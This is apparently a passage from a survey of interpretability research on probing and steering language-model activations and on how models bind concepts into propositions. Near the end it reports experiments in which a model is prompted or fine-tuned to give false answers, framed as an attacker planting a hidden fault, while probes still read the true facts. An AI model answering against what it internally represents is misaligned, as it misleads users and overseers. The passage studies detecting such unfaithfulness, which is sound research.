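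The evidence favours the idea that the direction follows the context. Both the swings between two speakers and the stability of the general questions fit this idea. If the model had come to accept the claims about chakras, some of its views on matters the conversation didn't mention should also have changed. The chakras conversation did reduce the model's accuracy on questions about what kind of system it is, from 90 to 63 per cent, but a model playing a god might well deny being a language model.

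A better test would train probes on texts in which the standards disagree. Explicit fiction is suitable, because it is fairly safe to assume that reading a story about Holmes doesn't change what a model believes about the world. For the claim that Holmes survived, a probe's verdicts on three prompts would reveal which standard it follows:

| The prompt contains | The world | Doyle's stories | The text so far | Watson |
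|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Final Problem" | Not true | True | False | False |
| A retelling that reveals the escape before Watson hears of it | Not true | True | True | False |
| The same retelling, continued until Holmes visits Watson | Not true | True | True | True |

The training set would need many such claims, including some that are true of the world but false in the story, because otherwise a probe that always output "not true" would fit the first column. A probe that had learned to track truth in the world, even within fiction, could then be applied to new claims in the chakras conversation. Its output might stay the same while that of a probe for the text so far reversed. If pushing the activations along the world probe's direction also affected what the model said after the user asked it to drop the role, there would be good reason to think that the belief had survived. If both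 probes reversed, the belief might have changed, or the world probe might have failed to generalise from stories to conversations. Testing the world probe on unrelated facts that were denied in passing in the same conversation would help to distinguish these explanations.

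## What changes when activations are moved along a direction

A probe's output can stay the same through fiction and role play even if the direction it reads has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by moving the model's activations along the direction. To learn about one belief, they also need to know how far the effects spread. Moving the activations could make the word "Yes" more likely, make the model more likely to treat any statement as true, or change only what it writes about the Eiffel Tower.

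### The operation and its controls

To steer a model, a researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and token with

h′ = h + α·v̂

Here v̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Some researchers push at only one token, and others at every token from the end of the prompt onwards. Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes α proportional to the length of h.

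Almost any large disturbance can change an answer, so the first control is a random vector of equal length. In an experiment on 4,000 factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model towards "unknown", using the difference between each model's mean activations on questions it couldn't answer and on those it could. On questions where a model's wrong answer changed between attempts, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively. A random direction raised them by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

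The same control undermined another apparent effect. Some questions had a wrong first answer but a correct one among five further attempts. Steering corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of these in the three models, while the random direction corrected 6, 6 and 9 per cent. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but Sadeghi and Becker reasonably conclude that steering changed the choice between nearly tied answers and did not retrieve the fact.

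Moving activations the same distance along two directions can disrupt the model by different amounts, because later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions after scaling each shift to change the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control than a random vector. The experimenter keeps the same activations, assigns "true" and "false" to them at random, fits a direction in the usual way and rescales it. The control is stricter because a mean difference from shuffled labels, like a real one, tends to lie where the activations vary a lot, whereas a random vector can point anywhere. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used shuffled labels to check its probes, but not for steering.

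Finally, asking the model unrelated questions shows whether moving its activations affects more than the target belief. A vector meant to change what the model believes about the Eiffel Tower should not change its answers about penguins.

### Good probes that steer badly

The direction that best detects a feature often isn't the one that best changes it. Marks and Tegmark had found this when they compared logistic regression with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker studied the whole range between two such extremes, using directions of the form

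w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction tilts away from features that vary for reasons other than class, but when λ is very large, it is the mean difference.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. But with the same side effect on neutral text, the best truthfulness probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An experimenter who steers with a probe's weights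 and sees little change may therefore just have chosen the wrong direction.

### Taking back an answer

A direction that affects only the next word is a poor candidate for a belief. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) looked for wider effects by studying retraction, in which a model says unprompted that the answer it just gave is wrong.

Yang and Jia asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and kept the wrong answers that the models could identify as wrong. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but elsewhere correctly give her birthplace as Chicago. They then gave the model the question followed by its wrong answer and let it continue. The models retracted 1.5 to 26 per cent of these answers, depending on the model and dataset.

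Yang and Jia trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers from three unrelated question sets. On the new answers, the probes were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. Yang and Jia conclude that models fail to retract a wrong answer because they believe it at that moment. In Chalmers's terms, this occurrent belief conflicts with a dispositional belief that a direct question would bring out.

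To test for a causal effect, they took the mean difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers in the unrelated sets and added or subtracted it at the last token of the new answer. They did not intervene at any later token. Moving activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all answers, while moving them towards "correct" reduced retraction to almost zero.

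Part of the effect came from changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped immediately after 74 per cent of its answers about people's birthplaces and professions. Pushing its activations towards "incorrect" lowered this to 0.2 per cent, and pushing them towards "correct" raised it to 99 per cent. When the model continued, it often added details such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the mistake.

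Yang and Jia tested whether anything else changed by adding "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue. Steering still had a large effect. They then copied individual parts of the steered model's attention into an unsteered run. Attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token, and value vectors determine what that information is.

| Llama-3.1-8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
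|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57% | 83% |
| Attention weights from the steered run | 59% | 77% |
| Value vectors from the steered run | 98% | 51% |
| Full steering towards "incorrect" | 97% | 50% |

Copying the value vectors reproduced nearly all of the effect of steering, so steering seems to work mainly by changing the information about the answer that later tokens receive. Steering also made the model attend more to the answer, but this accounts for little of the effect. On questions about the children of celebrities, copying the value vectors reproduced a smaller share of the effect.

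The same vectors still worked after Yang and Jia fine-tuned the model to say whether its answers were correct. On some maths problems, pushing the activations towards "incorrect" at the token where Llama had made a mistake led it to the right final answer 20 per cent of the time. The direction evidently affects what the model writes over several sentences, which a signal for answering "Yes" or "No" would not be expected to do.

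But the last column of the table also shows that the effect is unspecific, since about half of the answers the steered model took back were correct. Steering made the model treat whatever answer it had given as wrong, rather than helping it notice that Clinton was born in Chicago. A general signal of correctness would behave this way.

### The four criteria applied

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream and to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step.

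Large models did well on accuracy because the probes separated true statements from false ones. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which met the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate across the models. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

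But a general truth direction could meet all four criteria without containing any information about Paris or France. Meeting them is therefore evidence that the model has belief-like verdicts, but not that each belief has its own direction.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average effects can also hide a lot of variation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied mean-difference vectors for 40 kinds of behaviour to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that didn't, with the vector applied at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

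Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Steerability also depended on whether the intended answer was labelled "A" or "B", or was "Yes" or "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

An answer bias can produce reversals. Suppose that each unit of steering adds 0.5 to the score of the answer that shows the behaviour and 1.5 to the score of "Yes". The slope is then 2 where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 where "No" does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though steering moves half of the questions the wrong way.

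Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, which should have cancelled the answer signal. Either some of that signal remained, or later layers respond to the same push more strongly for some answers than for others, which balancing the data can't fix. The vectors also mostly worked when the prompt was changed, but less well when the new prompt had changed the model's normal behaviour. This is a problem for testing beliefs, because experimenters often want to push the model towards a claim it wouldn't normally accept.

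Later studies have looked for the causes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes several:

- The push may move activations outside their normal range.
- It may change other features that overlap with the intended one.
- Different inputs may need different strengths.
- A single fixed vector may be too simple to produce the intended change on every input.

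*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed into types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, the activation started on the negative side of the steering direction. The paper infers that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. This inference would be risky for beliefs, because if the direction runs from false to true, the activation for a claim the model firmly rejects should also start on the negative side.

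### Steering as a change in the prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a general account of what a push does. They treat the model as weighing up a latent concept, such as a psychopathic persona, against the alternative that the persona doesn't apply. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a hypothesis depend on its prior odds, from before the evidence, and on how strongly the evidence favours it. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence and that steering changes the prior:

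log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−δ)

The starting log prior odds are b, the steering strength is m, and a measures how effective the vector is. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is the weight of each, and δ makes later examples count for less.

The formula makes three predictions. As examples accumulate, the probability of answering in line with the persona should follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Increasing the steering strength should also produce an S-shaped curve. And the two effects should add up in log odds, so that steering changes the number of examples needed to reach even odds. That number is

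N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 4² = 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 2² = 4. Moderate steering can therefore change behaviour suddenly when the prompt already contains some evidence.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples and five personas. They fitted the formula's four constants to part of the data, then used it to predict the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual behaviour, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. "Yes" matched the persona on half of the questions and "No" on the other half, so a push towards "Yes" can't explain the results.

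The high correlation is compatible with the reversals Tan and colleagues found, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour. The account works only for moderate steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes outputs, so its success doesn't show that the network stores a prior separately from the evidence. "Belief" here means the probability the model assigns to a persona applying, which is different from treating a proposition as true.

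*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that decide when to act, for example by calling an external tool. In two Qwen3.5 models, steering changed how readily the model acted but hardly changed how well it distinguished cases where it should act from those where it shouldn't. Steering along a truth direction could likewise make a model accept more statements, both true and false, without changing how likely it considers one statement relative to another.

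### A test for one belief

Suppose an experimenter has found a direction thought to represent the proposition "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and moving activations along it makes the model more likely to accept that sentence. As in the earlier example with the vectors u, v and wᵢ, the direction could contain an answer signal, a general truth signal, something specific to the proposition, or a mixture of these. Four sets of questions can distinguish these possibilities.

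The first set consists of paraphrases, such as "Rome is home to the Eiffel Tower". The experimenter asks in some prompts whether the paraphrase is true and in others whether it is false, so a push towards "Yes" raises acceptance of the paraphrase in the first case and lowers it in the second.

The second set tests the claim's consequences in free text. A prompt might begin "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to", and the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Italy" and "France". These prompts must not include the claim itself. Otherwise, a general truth direction could make the model reason from the claim as if it were true, as happened when Schouten and colleagues steered premises.

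The third set contains statements that contradict the target, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would become less willing to accept these. The fourth contains unrelated statements, such as "The Statue of Liberty is in Madrid", and should include false ones that the model rejects about as firmly as it rejects the target.

The table gives invented shifts in the log odds of accepting each statement or, for the free text, in the log odds of "Italy" over "France". In each column, the direction carries only one kind of signal.

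| Questions | Answer signal | General truth | This belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | +2 if "Yes" accepts, −2 if "No" does | +2 | +2 |
| Consequences in free text | About 0 | About 0 | Above 0 |
| Contradictory statements | +2 if "Yes" accepts, −2 if "No" does | +2 | Below 0 |
| Unrelated statements | +2 if "Yes" accepts, −2 if "No" does | +2 | About 0 |

Now suppose the experimenter first asks only whether each statement is true. The log odds of accepting the target rise by 2.0, from −4.0 to −2.0, so its probability rises from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. Only 0.1 of the rise in log odds is specific to the Eiffel Tower, because the unrelated statements shift by 1.9 on average. The push multiplies the odds of accepting the target by about 7.4, and the specific part accounts for a factor of only 1.1.

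Even that difference may be noise. If there are 25 paraphrases and 25 controls, and the shifts in each set have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their means is about 0.14.

Asking whether the statements are false shows what the other 1.9 consists of. Let U be the effect of the answer signal, V that of general truth and S that of the specific belief. If the effects simply add up, the shifts in the log odds of acceptance are

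target: U + V + S when "Yes" accepts, and −U + V + S when "No" accepts

controls: U + V when "Yes" accepts, and −U + V when "No" accepts

If the controls shift by +1.9 when "Yes" means acceptance and by −1.7 when "No" does, then V is 0.1 and U is 1.8, so the direction is almost entirely an answer signal. If they shift by +1.9 in both cases, V is 1.9 and U is zero, so the direction carries a general truth signal.

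Using log odds matters because the same shift in log odds can change probability by very different amounts. A shift of 2 raises a statement's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but raises a probability of 0.25 per cent only to about 1.8. An experimenter who counted changed answers might find that the controls had flipped and the target hadn't, even though the intervention had shifted their log odds equally.

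The controls should also include claims that share the target's concepts, such as "The Louvre is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of wood", because the direction might only make the model write about Rome. A direction for the target belief should not affect the claim about wood and should have little effect on the claim about the Louvre.

### What a successful push leaves open

A direction could pass all of these tests without the model normally using it. Suppose the log odds of "true" are 2x + 2y, where x encodes whether the model classifies a statement as true and y is zero on every ordinary text. Adding 1 to y raises the log odds by 2, just as adding 1 to x does. Steering along y works because later layers respond to it, even though y never affects the model's output on ordinary text.

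Removing the component along a direction, or replacing it with its value from another ordinary prompt, tests more directly whether the model normally uses that direction. In the example, removing x removes the verdict, while removing y changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues used removal on features of a True/False probe. Yang and Jia instead found that their probe's score also predicted retraction when they weren't steering, which makes it less likely that steering created an effect with no counterpart in normal use.

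Moving the activations might also make the model suppose something rather than believe it, because a model telling a story in which the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome could give the same results. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could ask the steered model to leave any story aside and say where the tower really is. Even then, a general instruction to be factual might outweigh the effect of the steering.

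### What a failed push leaves open

A failed steering attempt is equally hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have used the wrong vector, place or strength. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how averaging activations over a whole reply dilutes the vector, because it mixes the one token that differs between two replies with many that don't.

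The effect of steering also depends on which layer is changed and by how much. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. Yang and Jia had to steer Olmo2-7B in later layers than the other two models. A small shift may have no effect, and a large one may make the text incoherent before the belief changes.

The model may also store the same information in more than one place. If steering changes the Eiffel Tower's location at one token, the model may still retrieve "Paris" from its weights at a later token. Steering would then fail because it changed only one copy, and a lasting change might require editing the weights. When Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in some models, they suggested three explanations, which the failure alone couldn't distinguish: the models might represent the concept nonlinearly, the method might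 have built a poor vector, or the models might not represent the concept at all.

Patching can narrow down why a steering vector failed. The experimenter could give the model a passage reporting that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, check that its output now directs tourists to Italy, and copy its activations at the words "Eiffel Tower" into a run without the passage. If the output of the second run also directs tourists to Italy, those activations contain information that the steering vector lacked. If it doesn't, the information may be at other tokens or in other layers.

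## How separate concepts are joined into one proposition

A model that represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome would have the same concepts of the tower, the city and location as an accurate model, and would differ only in how it joined them. A direction for each concept is therefore not enough to represent a belief. The model also needs binding, a record of which concept fills which role. Researchers have studied binding mostly with facts given in the prompt, such as where an invented person lives.

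### Why a sum of concepts is not enough

Suppose a network represents Alice as (1, 0, 0), Bob as (0, 1, 0) and *deceives* as (0, 0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its concepts. "Alice deceives Bob" and "Bob deceives Alice" both become (1, 1, 1). No probe could distinguish the two sentences, because its input would be the same for both.

Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), proposed a solution that gives a vector to each role as well as to each concept, or filler, that can occupy it. The network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products called the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. It then adds up the tables for all the filler-role pairs:

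code = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

For a small example, let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the role of deceiver be (1, 0) and that of deceived (1, 1). The relation itself would add a third pair, left out here. Alice as deceiver gives a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Bob as deceived gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two sentences now have different codes:

| Sentence | Rows of the code | Rows multiplied by (1, −1) | Rows multiplied by (0, 1) |
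|---|---|---|---|
| Alice deceives Bob | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0), which is Alice | (0, 1), which is Bob |
| Bob deceives Alice | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), which is Bob | (1, 0), which is Alice |

The last two columns show how to recover the fillers, which is called unbinding. The vector (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the deceiver role and 0 with the deceived role, so multiplying by it returns only the deceiver. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* stresses that binding and unbinding are both simple operations like this. Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), it can still be very accurate when one is. If each role vector is all zeros except for a single 1, the code has a separate slot for each role, as *On the Binding Problem in Artificial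 Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

A linear probe can read this code. Written as one list, the code for "Alice deceives Bob" is (1, 0, 1, 1). The first number minus the second is 1 if Alice is the deceiver, and the fourth number is 1 if Bob is the deceived. Adding these gives 2 for "Alice deceives Bob" and 0 for the reverse. A sentence with only one person in the right role would score 1, so a cut-off of 1.5 identifies the whole proposition. A weighted sum is enough to read the code even though forming it takes multiplication, so the need for binding is not evidence that models represent propositions nonlinearly.

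This works as long as the vector contains only one proposition. If a text says that Alice deceives Bob and Carol deceives Dan, the code is a sum that marks Alice and Carol as deceivers and Bob and Dan as deceived. The sum would be the same if Alice deceived Dan and Carol deceived Bob. One remedy is to multiply all three parts together, as deceiver ⊗ relation ⊗ deceived, so that each ordered proposition has its own vector. Another is to add a tag that shows which fillers belong together.

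The tensor product is also large, since fillers and roles of 20 numbers each produce a table of 400. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) proves that it is nonetheless the most general option, because a linear function of the tensor product can reproduce the code from any binding operation that distributes over addition. A network can therefore use a compressed version. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tested compressed versions when approximating how networks encode sequences of digits. Multiplying filler and role number by number, which keeps the vector's original length, failed with 20 numbers but did about as well as the tensor product with 60. Circular convolution, another compressed product, also needed 60 numbers, and even then it learned only one of two workable sets of roles.

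### Counting propositions

If a model instead stored a separate direction for every proposition, it could need far more directions than can all be perpendicular to one another. With 1,000 entities and 100 relations that each link an ordered pair of different entities, there are 1,000 × 999 × 100 = 99.9 million possible propositions. The residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, or one for about every 24,000 propositions.

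The directions may still fit, because they need not be exactly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses more directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even among 99.9 million random directions, no two are likely to have a cosine above 0.14. Garg and colleagues' proof that a layer can hold exponentially many linear features relies on there being room for so many nearly perpendicular directions.

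The overlaps cause more interference as more propositions become active. If ten are active, each with strength 1, the interference in the score of any other proposition is typically about √10/64, or 0.05. With 100 active, it is about 0.16, and nearly 70,000 inactive propositions would score above 0.5 by chance. The tensor product code also degrades gradually when overloaded. *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) describes it as saturating "gracefully" as structures become larger.

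The better argument against one stored direction per proposition is that the weights have too little room for them. To write or read a direction, the network needs the numbers that define it. Storing 4,096 numbers for each of 99.9 million propositions would take about 409 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as the whole model has. A compositional code needs one vector for each entity in each of two roles and one for each relation, which comes to 2,100 vectors, or 8.6 million numbers. It also lets a model represent a proposition the first time the model reads it. The model would have to learn a stored direction from examples, and most of the 99.9 million propositions will never have appeared in the training text.

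A model could store directions for a few thousand common propositions and compose the rest. Finding a direction for one proposition doesn't show that the model stored it, because the model could have computed it when needed as a compressed product of three concepts, which can also give each proposition a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the direction can be predicted from those of other propositions with the same parts.

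### Binding identifiers

The clearest evidence of how language models bind concepts comes from short passages about two or more people. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, or binding identifier, to the activations at each name and country:

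at "Alice": Alice + n₁, at "France": France + c₁

at "Bob": Bob + n₂, at "Thailand": Thailand + c₂

The vectors n₁ and c₁ can differ, but the model treats them as a match. When asked about Bob, it selects the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags contain no information about Alice or France, so they would be the same for any other first pair.

If this is right, copying the activations at "France" from one passage into another should make the model link France to whoever comes first in the new passage, and the experiment confirmed this. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position information for the two names, gradually moving them past each other. The answers barely changed, so the tag is not just the token's position.

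To manipulate the tags directly, they averaged the difference between the activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples. Because the countries varied, their contributions cancelled, leaving the difference between the two tags, c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the tags. When they did this, the model's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets at once brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

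The tags also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed them from passages about three people, which reduced the model to guessing, and replaced them with tags from other kinds of text. Tags from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the passages' own tags and 31 per cent for random vectors. Tags from short biographies restored it to only 47 per cent. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, though Feng and Steinhardt found that a model solved one question-answering task differently.

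In this scheme, "Alice lives in France" is represented by a match between two token positions, not by a single vector. Each activation is a plain sum, but detecting a match takes multiplication. Suppose each tag is +1 or −1, and a name and a country match if their tags are equal. A linear probe that reads both tokens computes x·(name's tag) + y·(country's tag) + z. Its scores for the two matching cases, x + y + z and −x − y + z, add up to 2z, and so do its scores for the two mismatches, so no cut-off can put both matches above both mismatches. A quadratic probe can detect matches because it can multiply the tags, and their product is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, which is presumably why a model can use a code like this easily.

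### Longer lists

Later work found that tags of this kind aren't the only method models use. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how a model retrieves the answer once it reaches the question. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They ran the model on a second text in which Ann comes second and loves pie, asked what Ann loves, and copied the last token's activation into the first run. The answer then depends on what the activation contains:

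- If it contains the place in the list, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original text.
- If it contains the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original text.
- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

When the list had 20 pairs or groups, place mattered most near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and the model relied more on the name and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that combined place, name and pointer. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, where 1 is identical. A formula based on place alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all the answers as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

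A model can recover the same pairing in several ways, so removing one kind of information might not change its answer. Short texts are also a poor guide to long ones, because with only two or three pairs, position in the list is nearly always enough to recover the pairing.

### From tagged words to a proposition

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding tags to read whole propositions from the activations of Tulu-2-13B. This version of Llama 2, trained to follow instructions, has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Each passage gives the names, countries, occupations and favourite foods of two people. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

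The method first finds the concepts. To get a direction for each name in the vocabulary, Feng and colleagues averaged the layer 20 activations for that name and subtracted the mean over all names. At each token, the probe returns the name whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. Similar probes detect countries, occupations and foods. In the example, the probes would identify Greg, Laura, *nurse* and *physicist*, but not who has which job.

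To find out, the method needs the part of the activation space that contains the tags. Feng and colleagues took passages with two people and moved both names' tags to their midpoint, and likewise the tags of the two attributes. The model could then only guess which attribute belonged to whom. Next they considered pushing the two names apart by a vector x in opposite directions and the two attributes apart by a vector y. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answer. With no push, F is 0.5. Pushing only the names apart doesn't help, because there is nothing to match them with. F rises only if x and y correspond to each other, which for small pushes gives approximately

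F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

The matrix H measures how strongly each direction at the names interacts with each direction at the attributes. Its entries are second derivatives of F, so it is a kind of Hessian. Feng and colleagues calculated H from the model itself, then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions by the strength of their interaction. The top 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap two people's tags. They also worked for the third person in passages about three people, although H was calculated from passages about two. A subspace trained directly to swap two people's tags failed to swap those of the second and third people.

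The method then scores how strongly any two tokens s and t belong together:

d(s, t) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ

hₛ and hₜ are the tokens' activations at layer 15, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. The formula keeps only the part of each activation that lies along these directions, gives more weight to the stronger ones, and takes the dot product of the two results.

Finally, the method attaches each attribute to the name with which it scores highest. If *nurse* scored 2.1 with Greg and 0.4 with Laura (invented numbers), the result would be WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The attribute's type determines the relation, so an occupation always gives WorksAs.

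### Accuracy and unfaithful answers

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes only on passages made from simple templates. They then tested the probes on similar passages that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model questions about each passage, such as what John's occupation is. The table gives the share of passages for which all six propositions were correct. The overlap is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct sets, divided by the number in either set.

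| Passages | All six correct, probes | All six correct, model's answers | Overlap, probes | Overlap, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
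| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The binding step contributes a great deal. When 50 random dimensions replaced the ones from H, the overlap on the templates was only 0.33. Recognising every concept but attaching half of them to the wrong person would give the same score, since three correct propositions, three wrong ones and three missed ones make an overlap of 3/9.

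Much of the drop in accuracy on stories and Spanish text comes from errors in recognising concepts. In Spanish, the food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent of passages. If the four concept probes made errors independently, all four would be right in about 35 per cent of passages. The figure for complete sets is 26 per cent, so binding errors would explain fairly little of the drop. The tags therefore seem to transfer to another language better than the concept directions do.

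Feng and colleagues tested their probes on passages that the model answered unfaithfully. Putting the sentence "Always answer the opposite." before each passage ruined the model's answers but had almost no effect on the probes. They also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden fault. The model then got every proposition wrong, while the probes' overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. In passages about men and women in stereotypically male or female jobs, the probes were biased towards the stereotype, but much less than the model's answers were. Some of the bias therefore arises when the model joins the concepts, and some when it answers.

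Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent the context accurately even when their answers don't reflect it. The test with opposite answers is fairly mild, because a model has to represent that Greg is a nurse in order to deny it. The probes also read the activations at the words of the passage, before any question, so there is no answer for them to pick up. This is an advantage over the truth probe of Lampinen and colleagues that reversed on "opposite day". The fine-tuned model is a harder test, because training had changed its weights and could have corrupted the binding too.

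The method decodes something closer to "the passage links Greg with nursing" than to "the model believes that Greg is a nurse". The final step attaches every attribute it finds to some name and has no way to express negation or doubt. Given "Greg is not a nurse", it would presumably still return WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It also couldn't handle "Alice deceives Bob", because both arguments are people and the method doesn't record who is deceiving whom. Feng and colleagues leave role binding to future work.

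### When the facts change

A model must also track facts that change during a story. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained BART and T5 models on text-based games and on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Probes on the words that mentioned an object could read its current state, such as whether a chest was empty. In the games, everything the probes reported was right for 95 to 97 per cent of objects or pairs of objects, but the entire situation was right in only 49 to 54 per cent of cases. For the beakers, the figures were about 75 per cent and 8 to 14 per cent. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 63 per cent of beakers.

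The probe for a beaker used only the model's representations of the words that described its initial contents. Those representations could reflect later instructions because the encoders in BART and T5 can use information from later words. The models behind most chatbots can't do this, so they must represent changes in some other way.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested such models on texts about seven boxes. The text first lists what is in each box and then describes objects being put in, removed or moved. It ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the right object. Tang and colleagues trained three kinds of linear probe on the residual stream at the final "the", mainly in CodeLlama-13B:

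| Probe | What it predicts | Accuracy on objects the text mentions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes an object is in, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Local | Whether an object is in the box the prompt asks about | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Mention | Whether the text mentions an object | High | Not given |

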